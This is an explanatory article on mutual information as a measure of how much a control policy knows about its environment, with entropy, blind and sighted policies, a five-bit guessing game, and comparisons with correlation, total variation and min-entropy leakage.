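# Mutual information as a measure of how much a policy knows about its environment

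## Policies, environments and uncertainty counted in bits

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures in bits how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Control theorists have applied it to policies. A policy is a rule that turns the state of an environment into an action, possibly with some randomness. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on or off in response to the temperature of a room. The mutual information between the temperature and the position of the switch measures how closely the switch follows the temperature. Whether it also measures how much the thermostat "knows" about the room depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what knowledge is.

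### State, action and outcome

Foam ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones both reduce the noise that reaches the eardrum. In both cases, the sound arriving from outside is the state of the environment, X, what the device does to it is the action, A, and the sound that reaches the eardrum is the outcome, Y. Ear plugs take the same action whatever the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones vary their action with the state by picking up the incoming sound with a microphone and playing an inverted copy of the wave, which cancels much of the original.

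X, A and Y are random variables, that is, quantities that take one of several values with certain probabilities. Capital letters stand for the variables and small letters for particular values. Two conditional distributions connect them. The policy, P(A|X), gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics, P(Y|X,A), give the probability of each outcome for each combination of state and action; for the headphones they cover how the two waves add up and how much sound leaks in around the cushions. A designer can choose the policy but has to take the dynamics as they are. The probability of a whole episode is then a product of three factors:

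P(x, a, y) = P(x) P(a|x) P(y|x, a)

The state comes first, then the action, then the outcome, which ends the episode. Real headphones repeat this cycle many thousands of times a second, but the model covers only one cycle.

The first factor, P(x), can describe states that don't arise by chance. Touchette (2000) points out in an MIT master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, that engineers rarely care how a device performs on one input. They want it to cope with a range of situations, and a probability distribution lets them analyze the whole range at once, even if each situation was exactly predictable.

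### Counting uncertainty

Touchette introduces the bit with a railway example adapted from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Several tracks run into a junction that can connect only one of them at a time to the line beyond. A signalman sets the junction for each train, and if he sets it for the wrong track, the train crashes. With one incoming track, he needs no information. With two, he needs one bit per train to know which track it is on. He needs two bits for four tracks and three for eight, because each additional bit doubles the number of tracks he can tell apart.

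Counting tracks is not quite enough, though. If two tracks lead into the junction but every train comes by the first, the signalman again needs no information. A good measure has to take account of how probable the alternatives are, and the entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication does this:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

Entropy is the sum over all states of log2(1/P(x)), weighted by each state's probability. The term log2(1/P(x)) is large for a rare state and zero for a certain one. A fair coin has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has less, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, because most tosses go the expected way. Five tosses of a fair coin can produce 32 equally likely sequences, so their entropy is log2 32 = 5 bits. Entropy is zero only when one state is certain, and for a given number of states it is largest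 when all are equally likely.

One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so that either answer rules out half of the possibilities. Someone who has to find an unknown string of five binary digits can ask whether each digit in turn is a 1, and will finish in exactly five questions. Starting with "Is it 10110?" is less informative, because the answer is no 31 times out of 32 and so has an entropy of only about 0.2 bits.

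On this reading, the figure of 0.469 bits for the lopsided coin is an average number of questions per toss over long runs, since a single toss takes at least one question. A questioner who takes the tosses in pairs can first ask whether both came up heads. The answer is yes 81 times in 100, and then no more questions are needed. With the best follow-up questions, the average is 1.29 per pair, or 0.645 per toss. Taking the tosses in threes lowers it to about 0.53 per toss. Shannon proved that larger groups bring the average as close to the entropy as one likes, and that no scheme of questions gets below it.

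Learning something about the state usually leaves some uncertainty behind. The conditional entropy H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. To compute it, one works out the entropy of X separately for each value of A and then averages, giving each value a weight equal to its probability:

H(X|A) = Σ P(a) H(X|A = a)

Suppose X is the toss of a fair coin and A is the report of a witness who is right nine times in ten. Before the report, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. If the witness reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 and the probability of tails is 0.1. These are the same probabilities as for the lopsided coin, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits. A report of tails leaves the same amount, so H(X|A) is 0.469 bits.

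The averaging matters more when some reports are more informative than others. Suppose a witness sees a string of five fair binary digits and reads out the whole string if it begins with 1, but otherwise says only that it begins with 0. Half the time no uncertainty remains, and the other half four digits are still unknown, which leaves 4 bits. The conditional entropy is the average, 2 bits, although no single report leaves exactly 2 bits.

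### A guessing game with five bits

A small guessing game puts all of these pieces in a setting where exact calculation is easy. A computer draws a string x of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and keeps it secret. A player enters a five-digit string a. The computer then produces an output y by the following rule:

- if a = x, the output is 00000;
- otherwise the output is x, unchanged.

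The player tries to make the output Y as predictable as possible over many rounds, which means minimizing its entropy. The secret string is the state X, which has 5 bits of entropy. The player's entry is the action A, the computer's output is the outcome Y, and the rule is the dynamics. The rule is deterministic, so P(y|x,a) is always 0 or 1, and the player controls only the policy P(A|X).

A player who always enters 00000 achieves nothing, because whenever the entry matches, the computer would have output 00000 anyway. A player who always enters 11111 does slightly better. In one round out of 32, the entry matches and turns 11111 into 00000, so over the long run 00000 comes up twice as often as it otherwise would and 11111 never comes up. A player who could read the secret string and copy it would make the output 00000 every time, so the output's entropy would be zero.

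Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* sorts the effects that a fixed action can have on the state into three classes, and the two fixed entries fall into different ones. Entering 00000 produces one-to-one transitions, which relabel the states or leave them alone and so conserve entropy. Entering 11111 produces many-to-one transitions, which merge several states into fewer and can lower entropy. The third class, one-to-many transitions, involves chance and can raise entropy. The guessing game has no transitions of this kind, but most real control problems do, because of disturbances such as a noisy motor or a gust of wind.

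### Blind and sighted policies

Two random variables are independent when the value of one makes no difference to the probabilities of the other. For a policy this condition reads

P(A|X) = P(A)

so that each action is as likely in one state as in any other. A policy that meets the condition is blind, and a policy that fails it is sighted. Control theorists use the terms open-loop and closed-loop for the same distinction. Touchette and Lloyd give the throttle and the hand brake as examples of open-loop control, and Touchette's thesis has the toaster, which heats up and ejects on schedule whether or not there is any bread in it.

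A blind policy can be random. A player who picks each digit by tossing a coin is blind, just like one who enters 11111 every time. A blind player can also know something about the game. If the computer were biased and drew 10110 in half of all rounds, a player who had noticed this could enter 10110 every time and match half the rounds. The policy would still be blind, since the entry does not change with the string the computer holds. Touchette likewise allows open-loop control to exploit the statistics or geometry of a system, but not its actual state at the time.

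Independence is also symmetric. By Bayes' rule, P(A|X) = P(A) implies P(X|A) = P(X), so an onlooker who sees a blind player's entry learns nothing about the secret string. The conditional entropy H(X|A) never exceeds H(X), and the two are equal exactly when X and A are independent, so the onlooker's uncertainty about the string is still 5 bits after seeing the entry.

The distinction is weak because it puts very different policies into one class. Suppose one player sees the first digit of the secret string and enters that digit followed by 1111. The entry 11111 then has a probability of 1 when the string begins with 1 and 0 when it begins with 0, against one half overall, so the policy is not independent of the string and counts as sighted. It matches the string once in 16 rounds on average, twice as often as a blind entry does. Another player sees all five digits and copies them. This policy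 is also sighted, but it matches in every round. An onlooker who knows how the players choose would have 4 bits of uncertainty left about the string after seeing the first player's entry and none after seeing the copier's.

A policy needs very little information about its environment to count as sighted. Suppose a player sees the secret string in one randomly chosen round out of a thousand, copies it in that round, and enters 11111 in all the others. This policy is sighted, but it leaves the onlooker with about 4.995 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty, so for most purposes we would group it with the player who never looks.

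### Where the idea comes from

Wiener held that control engineering and communication engineering had essentially the same problems, and that the notion of a message was central to both. Touchette remarks that Wiener did surprisingly little to develop this idea into a quantitative theory. Shannon's theory supplied the missing quantity, which depends only on the number of messages and their probabilities, not their meaning. Touchette likewise holds that a controller's performance depends on how much information it has, regardless of what that information means.

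Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who supervised the thesis, published the central result in 2000 in a short letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They write C for the controller's state, which corresponds to the action A, and X' for the outcome. They treat control as open-loop when the controller has no correlation with the system it acts on, so that the mutual information I(X;C) is zero. Mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so their longer 2004 paper defines control as open-loop if I(X;C) = 0 and closed-loop otherwise. They needed the quantity for a theorem that limits how much a closed-loop controller can gain over an open-loop one. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) describe the theorem as an early one on how information about the world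 relates to success in it, and note that it covers only entropy reduction over a single time step.

The more recent terms "blind" and "sighted" come from a two-part explainer of the theorem that Harwood co-wrote for the web forum LessWrong. The first part is dated 15 December 2025 in GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations* index. The explainer also spells out a point left implicit in the 2004 definition, which is that the amount of mutual information can measure how sighted a policy is, whereas independence can only hold or fail.

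## From independence to mutual information

The mutual information between state and action is the average fall in an onlooker's uncertainty about the state when the onlooker learns the action:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

In the guessing game, the mutual information is 0 bits for a blind player, about 0.005 bits for the player who looks in one round out of a thousand, 1 bit for the player who sees only the first digit, and 5 bits for the copier.

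### Three forms of one quantity

The same number comes out if the calculation starts from the action:

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X)

Here H(A) measures how varied the policy's behavior is, and H(A|X) is the part of that variety due to chance inside the policy. A player who tosses a coin for each digit has H(A) = 5, but all of it is chance, so H(A|X) is also 5 and the difference is zero. The one-digit player uses two entries equally often and leaves nothing to chance, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This form also shows that mutual information can't exceed H(A), so a thermostat with two switch positions can't have more than 1 bit of mutual information with the temperature, however good its sensor is.

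The two forms agree because the entropy of the pair (X,A) doesn't depend on which member comes first. It equals H(X) + H(A|X), and it also equals H(A) + H(X|A). Rearranging gives a symmetric version:

I(X;A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X,A)

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wrote all three expressions for a noisy channel, with the transmitted signal in place of the state and the received signal in place of the action. He interpreted the symmetric expression as the number of bits the two signals have in common.

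Shannon also explained why counting the correct digits overstates how much information a channel transmits. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 fair binary digits a second and noise flips 1 in 100 of them. The recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit, so the true rate is 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. Counting the correct digits would give 990. If the noise were so heavy that the received digits were independent of the transmitted ones, half would still match by chance, and the count would give 500 bits a second, even though the recipient could do equally well by flipping a coin.

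Shannon imagined an observer who sees both the sent and received signals and sends corrections over a second channel. He proved that the second channel can repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity is 81 bits a second, but not if its capacity is smaller.

Another way to write mutual information uses relative entropy, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

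D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log2 [P(z) / Q(z)]

Writing out H(X) − H(X|A) gives the average of log2 [P(x|a) / P(x)], and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(a) turns this into

I(X;A) = Σ P(x,a) log2 [P(x,a) / (P(x) P(a))]

Mutual information is the relative entropy between the joint distribution P(x,a) and the product P(x)P(a). The joint distribution describes what happens under the policy. The product describes what would happen if states and actions kept their own frequencies but were independent. For the one-digit player, there are 32 strings and 2 entries, which make 64 possible combinations. Only 32 of them occur, each with probability 1/32, where the product would give 1/64. The ratio is 2 for each of these combinations and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the average is 1 bit.

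### Why only blind policies score zero

The relative-entropy form makes it possible to prove that mutual information is never negative and that it vanishes only under independence. The proof needs one fact about natural logarithms, which is that ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. (The straight line t − 1 touches the curve ln t at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Taking t = P(x)P(a)/P(x,a) for each combination that can occur, and averaging, gives

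−I(X;A) × ln 2 = Σ P(x,a) ln [P(x)P(a) / P(x,a)] ≤ Σ [P(x)P(a) − P(x,a)] ≤ 0

All the sums run over combinations of x and a with P(x,a) > 0. The last step holds because the joint probabilities of those combinations add up to 1, while the products P(x)P(a) add up to at most 1. So I(X;A) ≥ 0.

I(X;A) is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first means that P(x,a) = P(x)P(a) for every combination that occurs. Equality in the second means that the products P(x)P(a) for those combinations add up to 1, so the product is zero for every combination that never occurs. The joint distribution then equals the product everywhere, which is the definition of independence. Conversely, if X and A are independent, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so I(X;A) is zero. Checking whether I(X;A) is zero is therefore equivalent to the earlier yes-or-no test for independence.

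One might still doubt that a policy at zero deserves to be called blind. The word suggests the lack of a sensor, and mutual information takes no account of what is inside a policy. What justifies the word is the formula for the outcome:

P(y) = Σ P(x) P(a|x) P(y|x,a)

This formula depends on the policy only through P(a|x). If I(X;A) = 0, then P(a|x) equals P(a) in every state that can occur, and the formula becomes the one for a policy that draws its action from P(a) without consulting the state. Nobody could distinguish the two policies from a record of states, actions and outcomes, however long. For example, a player might read the whole secret string, toss a coin for each digit, and change the digits for which the coin lands heads. Every entry is then equally likely whatever the string was, so the player matches it once in 32 rounds on average, as often as someone who never looked at it.

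Touchette and Lloyd show that a closed-loop controller works like an open-loop controller that faces P(x|a) instead of P(x). When the one-digit player enters 01111, the secret string is always one of the 16 that begin with 0, whereas it could be any of the 32 strings when a blind player makes the same entry. When the mutual information is zero, P(x|a) equals P(x) for every action, and the closed-loop controller has no advantage.

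States that never occur do not affect mutual information. A fire alarm in a building that cannot burn has zero bits of mutual information with the building, even if the alarm would work perfectly elsewhere.

### Bits as evidence that a policy is sighted

The relative-entropy form can also be read as a measure of evidence, without reference to uncertainty about the state. Suppose an observer sees the state and the action in a series of independent trials and wants to find out whether the action depends on the state. Under one hypothesis, the policy is sighted, and the pairs come from a known joint distribution P(x,a). Under the other, the policy is blind but has the same action frequencies, and the pairs come from P(x)P(a). By Bayes' rule, each trial multiplies the odds in favor of the sighted policy by P(x,a)/(P(x)P(a)). The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the weight of the evidence in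 bits, and each bit doubles the odds. It is also the pointwise information that the action carries about the state. If the policy is sighted, the average weight per trial is I(X;A).

A policy that faces a fair coin toss and takes the matching action 89 times in 100 has almost exactly 0.5 bits of mutual information with the coin. Each match multiplies the odds that the policy is sighted by 0.89/0.5 = 1.78, which is 0.83 bits of evidence for sight. Each mismatch multiplies those odds by 0.22, which is 2.18 bits of evidence that the policy is blind. Because matches are much more common, the average is half a bit per trial in favor of sight. After 20 trials the expected total is 10 bits, a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, so an observer who started at even odds can expect to end near 1,000 to 1.

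That figure is an average on the logarithmic scale, and individual runs vary widely around it. The most common result in 20 trials is two mismatches, which gives odds of about 1,560 to 1. The odds are about 190 to 1 with three mismatches and about 100,000 to 1 with none. Averaging the odds themselves would give roughly 13,000 to 1, because the few runs with no mismatches contribute most of the sum.

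If the policy is blind, evidence accumulates in the opposite direction, and somewhat faster. A blind policy with the same frequencies matches half the time, so each trial adds 0.83 bits in half the cases and subtracts 2.18 in the other half, an average loss of 0.68 bits. This rate is the relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, and it generally differs from the mutual information.

On the evidential reading, a player who looks in one round out of a thousand gives an onlooker about 0.005 bits of evidence a round, so the onlooker needs around 2,000 rounds to collect 10 bits. The player looks about twice in that time, and nearly all the evidence comes from those two rounds, at 5 bits each. Under the yes-or-no notion, this player correctly counts as not blind, but an onlooker needs many rounds to find that out, and more still if the joint distribution has to be estimated from the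 same trials.

### Information about the parts of a state

Most states have parts, and a policy can respond to some of them and not to others. Keeping track of this requires conditional mutual information, which is the average fall in uncertainty about one variable that a second one brings to someone who already knows a third:

I(X;A|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Z,A)

As *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) sets out, this quantity is also never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and A are independent given Z. For a state with two parts, the chain rule says

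I(X1,X2;A) = I(X1;A) + I(X2;A|X1)

The entropy of a pair is the entropy of the first member plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first. The same equation holds when every term is also conditioned on A, and subtracting this version from the original gives the chain rule for mutual information.

A variable can carry information about a pair of variables but none about either one alone. Take a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If X1 and X2 are the positions of the lower and upper switches, the lamp's state is A = X1 XOR X2, where XOR yields 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose each switch is up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. Someone who sees only the lamp learns nothing about either switch alone, so I(X1;A) = I(X2;A) = 0. But someone who also knows the position of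 the lower switch can work out the upper one, so I(X2;A|X1) = 1 bit. By the chain rule, I(X1,X2;A) = I(X1;A) + I(X2;A|X1) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Testing one feature of the environment at a time therefore cannot establish that a policy is blind. A controller might pass the test for temperature and the test for humidity, yet still depend on the combination of the two.

Two parts can also carry the same information. If X2 is a copy of X1 and the action copies their shared value, the action carries 1 bit about each part but only 1 bit about the pair, because the second term of the chain rule is zero. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, apply this to a controller that acts repeatedly on the same system. The information used at each step lowers the system's entropy only by the mutual information between the state and the latest action, conditional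 on all earlier actions. A controller therefore gains nothing by measuring an unchanged quantity a second time.

The simple case of independent parts and separate policies lies between these two extremes. Three thermostats in unconnected rooms, with half a bit each, have 1.5 bits in total. The amounts add because of the logarithm. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022) point out in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*. Two systems with N states each have N² states together, but only twice the information of one.

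### Correlation and total variation

The best-known alternative to mutual information is the correlation coefficient, which measures only how well a straight line predicts one variable from the other. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too cold, right or too hot, and code these states as X = −1, 0 and 1. An alarm sounds when the room is too cold or too hot, so its action is A = X². The correlation between X and A is exactly zero because the cold and hot cases cancel. But the state completely determines the action, so the mutual information is the action's full entropy, 0.918 bits.

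*On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) gives a continuous example. If X is uniform between −1 and 1, its correlation with 5X³ − 3X is zero, even though X determines the value of 5X³ − 3X. Correlation also requires numbers. The strings in the guessing game have no natural order, so any correlation between string and entry would depend on how we numbered them.

Total variation distance avoids both problems. Like mutual information, it compares the joint distribution with the product, but it uses differences where mutual information uses ratios:

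TV = ½ Σ |P(x,a) − P(x)P(a)|

The total variation distance (TV) is zero exactly when the state and the action are independent. If an onlooker gives even odds to the sighted and the blind hypotheses and sees one trial, their best verdict is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. For a policy that copies k fair binary digits, the distance is 1 − 2^(−k), which is 0.5 for one digit, 0.969 for five and 0.999 for ten. The distance is almost the same for five digits as for ten because the copying is almost certain to be noticed in both cases, whereas the mutual information is 5 bits for one and 10 bits for the other. Total variation measures how easy it is to detect that a policy uses what it sees, and this becomes easy even when the policy sees little.

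Requiring additivity rules out most other ways of comparing the joint distribution with the product. Total variation and relative entropy both belong to a family called f-divergences, which average some convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. *All you need is log* (2026) reports a theorem that the only members of this family that add up over independent parts are relative entropy, relative entropy with the two distributions exchanged, and positive combinations of the two. The exchanged version is infinite whenever the policy rules out a combination that the product allows, so it can't distinguish the one-digit player from the full copier. Any combination that includes it has the same defect, which leaves only mutual information.

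### What the axioms single out

Another way to justify a measure is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one candidate has them all. Shannon did this for entropy, with three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities. For equally likely alternatives, it should grow with their number. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the total should be the weighted sum of the parts. For example, a choice between three alternatives with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.459 bits. Making the same choice with a fair coin toss followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 also gives 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits. Shannon proved that only entropy H satisfies all three requirements, up to the choice of unit.

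The theorem singles out entropy and does not directly apply to mutual information. Shannon gave the theorem little weight, calling it "in no way necessary" for his theory, and expected the real justification for his definitions to come from their implications. The theorem about the correction channel is one such implication, since it shows that H(X|A) is the right amount to subtract from H(X).

Decades later, Fullwood (2021), in *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information*, proved that six axioms determine mutual information itself up to a constant factor. The measure must be continuous and symmetric, depend only on the probabilities, and be zero when one of the variables is constant. The fifth axiom applies when a preliminary random choice, which can be read off from either variable, decides which of several pairs of variables is used. The total information must then equal the entropy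 of that choice plus the average information within the pairs. The sixth applies to chains of three variables in which the first and last together determine the middle one. The information between the first and last must equal the sum of the information across the two links minus the entropy of the middle variable. In the guessing game, the string, its first two digits and its first digit form such a chain, and the information between the string and its first digit is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit.

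If we drop an axiom, a measure other than mutual information can satisfy the rest. The joint entropy H(X,A) satisfies every axiom except the one about constants, so it would give 5 bits to the player who always enters 11111. Conditional entropy satisfies every axiom except symmetry. The axiom about chains is less obvious than the others, and someone who doesn't already want mutual information might not require it. Fullwood says that the wider significance of such chains is still unclear.

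Rényi's seven postulates were for measures of dependence in general. He asked that such a measure

- exist for every pair of variables that aren't constant;
- treat the two variables alike;
- lie between 0 and 1;
- equal 0 exactly when the variables are independent;
- equal 1 whenever one variable is a function of the other;
- stay the same under any one-to-one relabeling of the values;
- agree with the size of the correlation coefficient when the two variables are jointly normal, that is, when they follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

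Mutual information is symmetric in the two variables, is zero exactly when they are independent, and doesn't change when their values are relabeled. (Blurring the labels can lower it but never raise it, by the data-processing inequality.) It doesn't stay between 0 and 1, as the postulates require, since a policy that copies k fair binary digits has k bits of mutual information. The statistician E. H. Linfoot had proposed rescaling it to that range with the formula √(1 − e^(−2I)), where I is in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. Rényi wrote that the result satisfies all seven postulates, but it doesn't for variables with finitely many values. A policy that copies one fair binary digit has 0.693 natural units of mutual information, which the formula turns into 0.866, although the action is a function of the state and should score 1. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation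 as Measures of Dependence*, likewise says that only one of the measures Rényi considered satisfies all seven.

That measure is maximal correlation, the highest correlation that can be reached by assigning numbers to the states and actions. It correctly gives the alarm with A = X² a score of 1. But Rényi noted that it reaches 1 whenever some feature of one variable coincides with some feature of the other, so the one-digit player and the full copier both score 1. So does a machine that acts at random except that it rings a bell exactly when a one-in-a-million fault occurs, although the mutual information between its actions and the fault is only about 0.00002 bits.

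The machine also shows that maximal correlation can jump after a small change in the probabilities. The score stays at 1 however rare the fault becomes and falls to 0 only when the fault disappears. *Four simple axioms of dependence measures* proves that a measure can't be continuous if it is defined for all bounded, nonconstant real-valued variables and unchanged by one-to-one relabeling. Mutual information is both continuous and unchanged by such relabeling when the sets of states and actions are fixed and finite.

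Rényi's postulates therefore don't single out mutual information, and he didn't claim that they single out any measure. He remarked that maximal correlation was superior in many respects but didn't make other measures superfluous. His postulates describe a scale from no dependence to complete dependence, but a count of bits needs a scale with no upper limit, because there is always more state to know about.

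### The chance of a correct guess

The most serious rival to mutual information comes from computer security, where researchers ask how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. By 2009 most had settled on mutual information as the measure. Geoffrey Smith objected in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that it is a poor guarantee of security against an adversary who needs just one correct guess. The secret corresponds to the state, the output to the action and the adversary to the onlooker.

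Smith's alternative starts from the chance that the best single guess is right. Without the output, this chance is the probability of the most likely state. With the output, it is the probability of the most likely state given that output, averaged over all outputs. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance increases:

leakage = log2 [chance of a correct guess with A / chance of a correct guess without A]

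Smith's two main examples, applied here to a string of 16 fair binary digits, are an all-or-nothing policy and a three-digit policy. The all-or-nothing policy reveals the whole string if it ends in 000 and otherwise takes one fixed action. The three-digit policy always reveals only the last three digits. The all-or-nothing policy has 2.17 bits of mutual information with the string, an average of 16 bits in an eighth of the cases and 0.19 bits in the rest. The three-digit policy has 3 bits, so by this measure it reveals more. But an onlooker who sees the action can guess the whole string correctly 1 time in 8 under the all-or-nothing policy, and only 1 time in 8,192 under the three-digit policy.

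| What the action reveals | Mutual information (bits) | Total variation | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 digits if the last three are 000, otherwise only that they are not | 2.17 | 0.234 | 1 in 8 | 13.0 |
| The last three digits | 3 | 0.875 | 1 in 8,192 | 3 |
| All but the last three digits | 13 | 0.9999 | 1 in 8 | 13 |

The numbers are correct, and for some tasks they are enough to decide which view is better. In a 16-digit version of the guessing game that paid only for exact matches, a player with the all-or-nothing view of the string would win about a thousand times as often as a player who always saw three digits, but mutual information would wrongly rank the second player higher.

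*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies that the order depends on the distribution of the secret. If no string ever ends in 000, the all-or-nothing policy always takes the same action and reveals nothing, while the three-digit policy still helps the guesser. This is true, but it is a weak defense of mutual information, which also depends on the distribution of the state. Smith's objection still holds when the strings are uniformly distributed.

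The third row of the table, also from Smith's paper, shows what his own measure misses. When a policy reveals all but the last three digits, an onlooker can guess the string correctly 1 time in 8, so the leakage is practically the same as for the all-or-nothing policy. Yet this onlooker can always narrow the string to 8 possibilities, while the all-or-nothing policy usually leaves over 57,000. Smith notes that an adversary with several guesses would prefer to see all but three digits, but that if a wrong guess set off an alarm, the all-or-nothing policy might be more dangerous, because its onlooker knows when it is safe to guess. He concludes that a single number can hardly capture such a range of threats, but that the chance of one correct guess is basic enough to build on.

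*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) distinguishes the two measures by the number of observations. Mutual information is an average, which suits a channel that people use many times, but an adversary may see only one output. Later researchers extended Smith's measure to adversaries who get a payoff for partly correct guesses. They also proved that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, a channel's maximum leakage over all distributions of the secret is no greater under the extended measure than under Smith's. The maximum under Smith's measure is therefore an upper bound on leakage for any such adversary, even when nobody knows what the adversary wants to learn.

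Unlike mutual information, though, min-entropy leakage can be zero for a sighted policy, which is a defect in a replacement for the yes-or-no notion of blindness. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a witness reports each toss correctly eight times in ten, heads is still more likely than tails even after a report of tails. The best guess is therefore always heads, and the leakage is zero. But the report depends on the toss, and the mutual information between them is 0.105 bits. An onlooker who had to set odds on each toss, or who collected reports from several such witnesses, would find the reports useful.

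Smith's measure is also not symmetric, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out. Under the all-or-nothing policy, seeing the action raises the chance of guessing the string by 13 bits, while seeing the string raises the chance of guessing the action by only 0.19 bits, because the fixed action was already likely to be the right guess. With min-entropy leakage, therefore, how much the action reveals about the state can differ from how closely the action follows the state.

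Smith raises a further concern about repeated observations. Suppose an onlooker can test either whether the 16-digit string equals a particular guess or whether it lies in the lower half of the range. Either test doubles the chance of naming the string correctly, so the leakage is 1 bit in each case. But after 16 equality tests the chance is still only 17 in 65,536, while 16 successive halvings identify the string with certainty. The mutual information differs even for a single test, at about 0.0003 bits for the equality test and 1 bit for the halving test. By the chain rule, the 16 halvings add up to the full 16 bits.

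## What it means to say that a policy knows two bits

Suppose a player in the guessing game sees the first two digits of the secret string and enters them followed by 111. An onlooker who knows how this player chooses sees the entry 10111. The onlooker can conclude that the string begins with 10 but learns nothing about its last three digits, so 8 of the 32 equally likely strings remain possible. The entries 00111, 01111 and 11111 also leave 8 strings each. Therefore

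H(X) = log2 32 = 5 bits

H(X|A) = log2 8 = 3 bits

I(X;A) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits

Here the mutual information agrees with ordinary speech, in which we would say that the player knows two of the five digits.

### Sorting states into groups

The player's four possible entries sort the 32 strings into four groups of eight. From the entry, the onlooker learns which group the string is in, which would otherwise take two yes-or-no questions. Any rule that divides the strings into four equal groups, with a different entry for each, gives 2 bits, whether or not it depends on the first two digits.

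In Touchette and Lloyd's general description of closed-loop controllers, each action corresponds to the set of states in which the controller might take it, and together these sets cover every state that can occur. If the policy involves chance, the sets can overlap. For example, a player might toss a coin in each round, enter the first digit followed by 1111 after heads, and enter 0000 followed by the last digit after tails. This player also uses four entries equally often, but each entry is compatible with 16 strings and each string belongs to two of the sets, so the mutual information is only 5 − 4 = 1 bit.

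All of this assumes that the onlooker knows the policy. Suppose instead that the onlooker thinks the player is equally likely to copy two digits or to always enter 10111 without looking. After seeing the entry 10111, the onlooker should think it four times as likely that the player never looks as that the player copies. The probability that the string begins with 10 is then only 0.4, instead of 1.

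In a forum comment, Vikrant Varma gives the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that XORs a message with a random key of the same length. Someone who sees the result but not the key learns nothing about the message. A player could disguise the two copied digits this way with a two-digit key. If the player keeps one key for the whole game, the policy still has 2 bits of mutual information with the string, because the strings still fall into four groups according to the entry they produce. An onlooker without the key can't use these bits at first, but can work out the key from a single round in which they see both the string and the entry. If the player draws a new key for every round and nobody records it, the policy is blind, like that of the player who reads the whole string and changes its digits by coin toss.

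### Half a bit

Groups are less help with fractions of a bit. Suppose a sensor reads one fair binary digit, errs with probability e, and the policy copies the reading. The mutual information is

I(X;A) = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

H(e) is the onlooker's remaining uncertainty about whether the reading was wrong. At e = 0.11 it is 0.5 bits, so the policy has half a bit of information, the same as the policy that matched a coin toss 89 times in 100.

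The policy knows half a bit about each binary digit, and over 1,000 rounds its actions match about 890 of the digits. Shannon's correction channel only has to transmit the positions of the errors, since a binary digit known to be wrong can be flipped. There are about 2^495 ways to place exactly 110 errors among 1,000 positions, so the channel would have to supply about 500 of the 1,000 bits.

A policy that copies the digit in half of the rounds and openly passes in the others also has half a bit per round. Someone watching this policy is certain about 500 digits and knows nothing about the other 500, while someone watching the noisy policy is 89 percent sure of every digit.

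The number of bits can differ a good deal from what the error rate suggests:

| Chance of error, e | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Mutual information measures how much a policy's actions reveal about the state, whether or not the actions are correct. A sensor that is right 60 percent of the time gives only 0.029 bits, while one that is always wrong gives a full bit, because an onlooker who knows it is always wrong can reverse each reading. This is odd if we take "knows" literally. We wouldn't ordinarily say that somebody who answered every yes-or-no question wrongly knew the answers, even though a listener who noticed the pattern could learn all of them.

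### An alarm that is always right

Consider a fire alarm that sounds exactly when there is a fire, in a building that has a fire on 1 day in 1,024. The alarm never makes a mistake, so nothing about X is uncertain once A is known, and the mutual information is the whole entropy of X:

I(X;A) = H(X) = (1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 = 0.011 bits

By this measure, a perfect fire alarm has about one forty-fifth as much information as the sensor that misreads a fair digit 11 percent of the time. There is very little to find out on nearly all days, because anyone could predict that there would be no fire.

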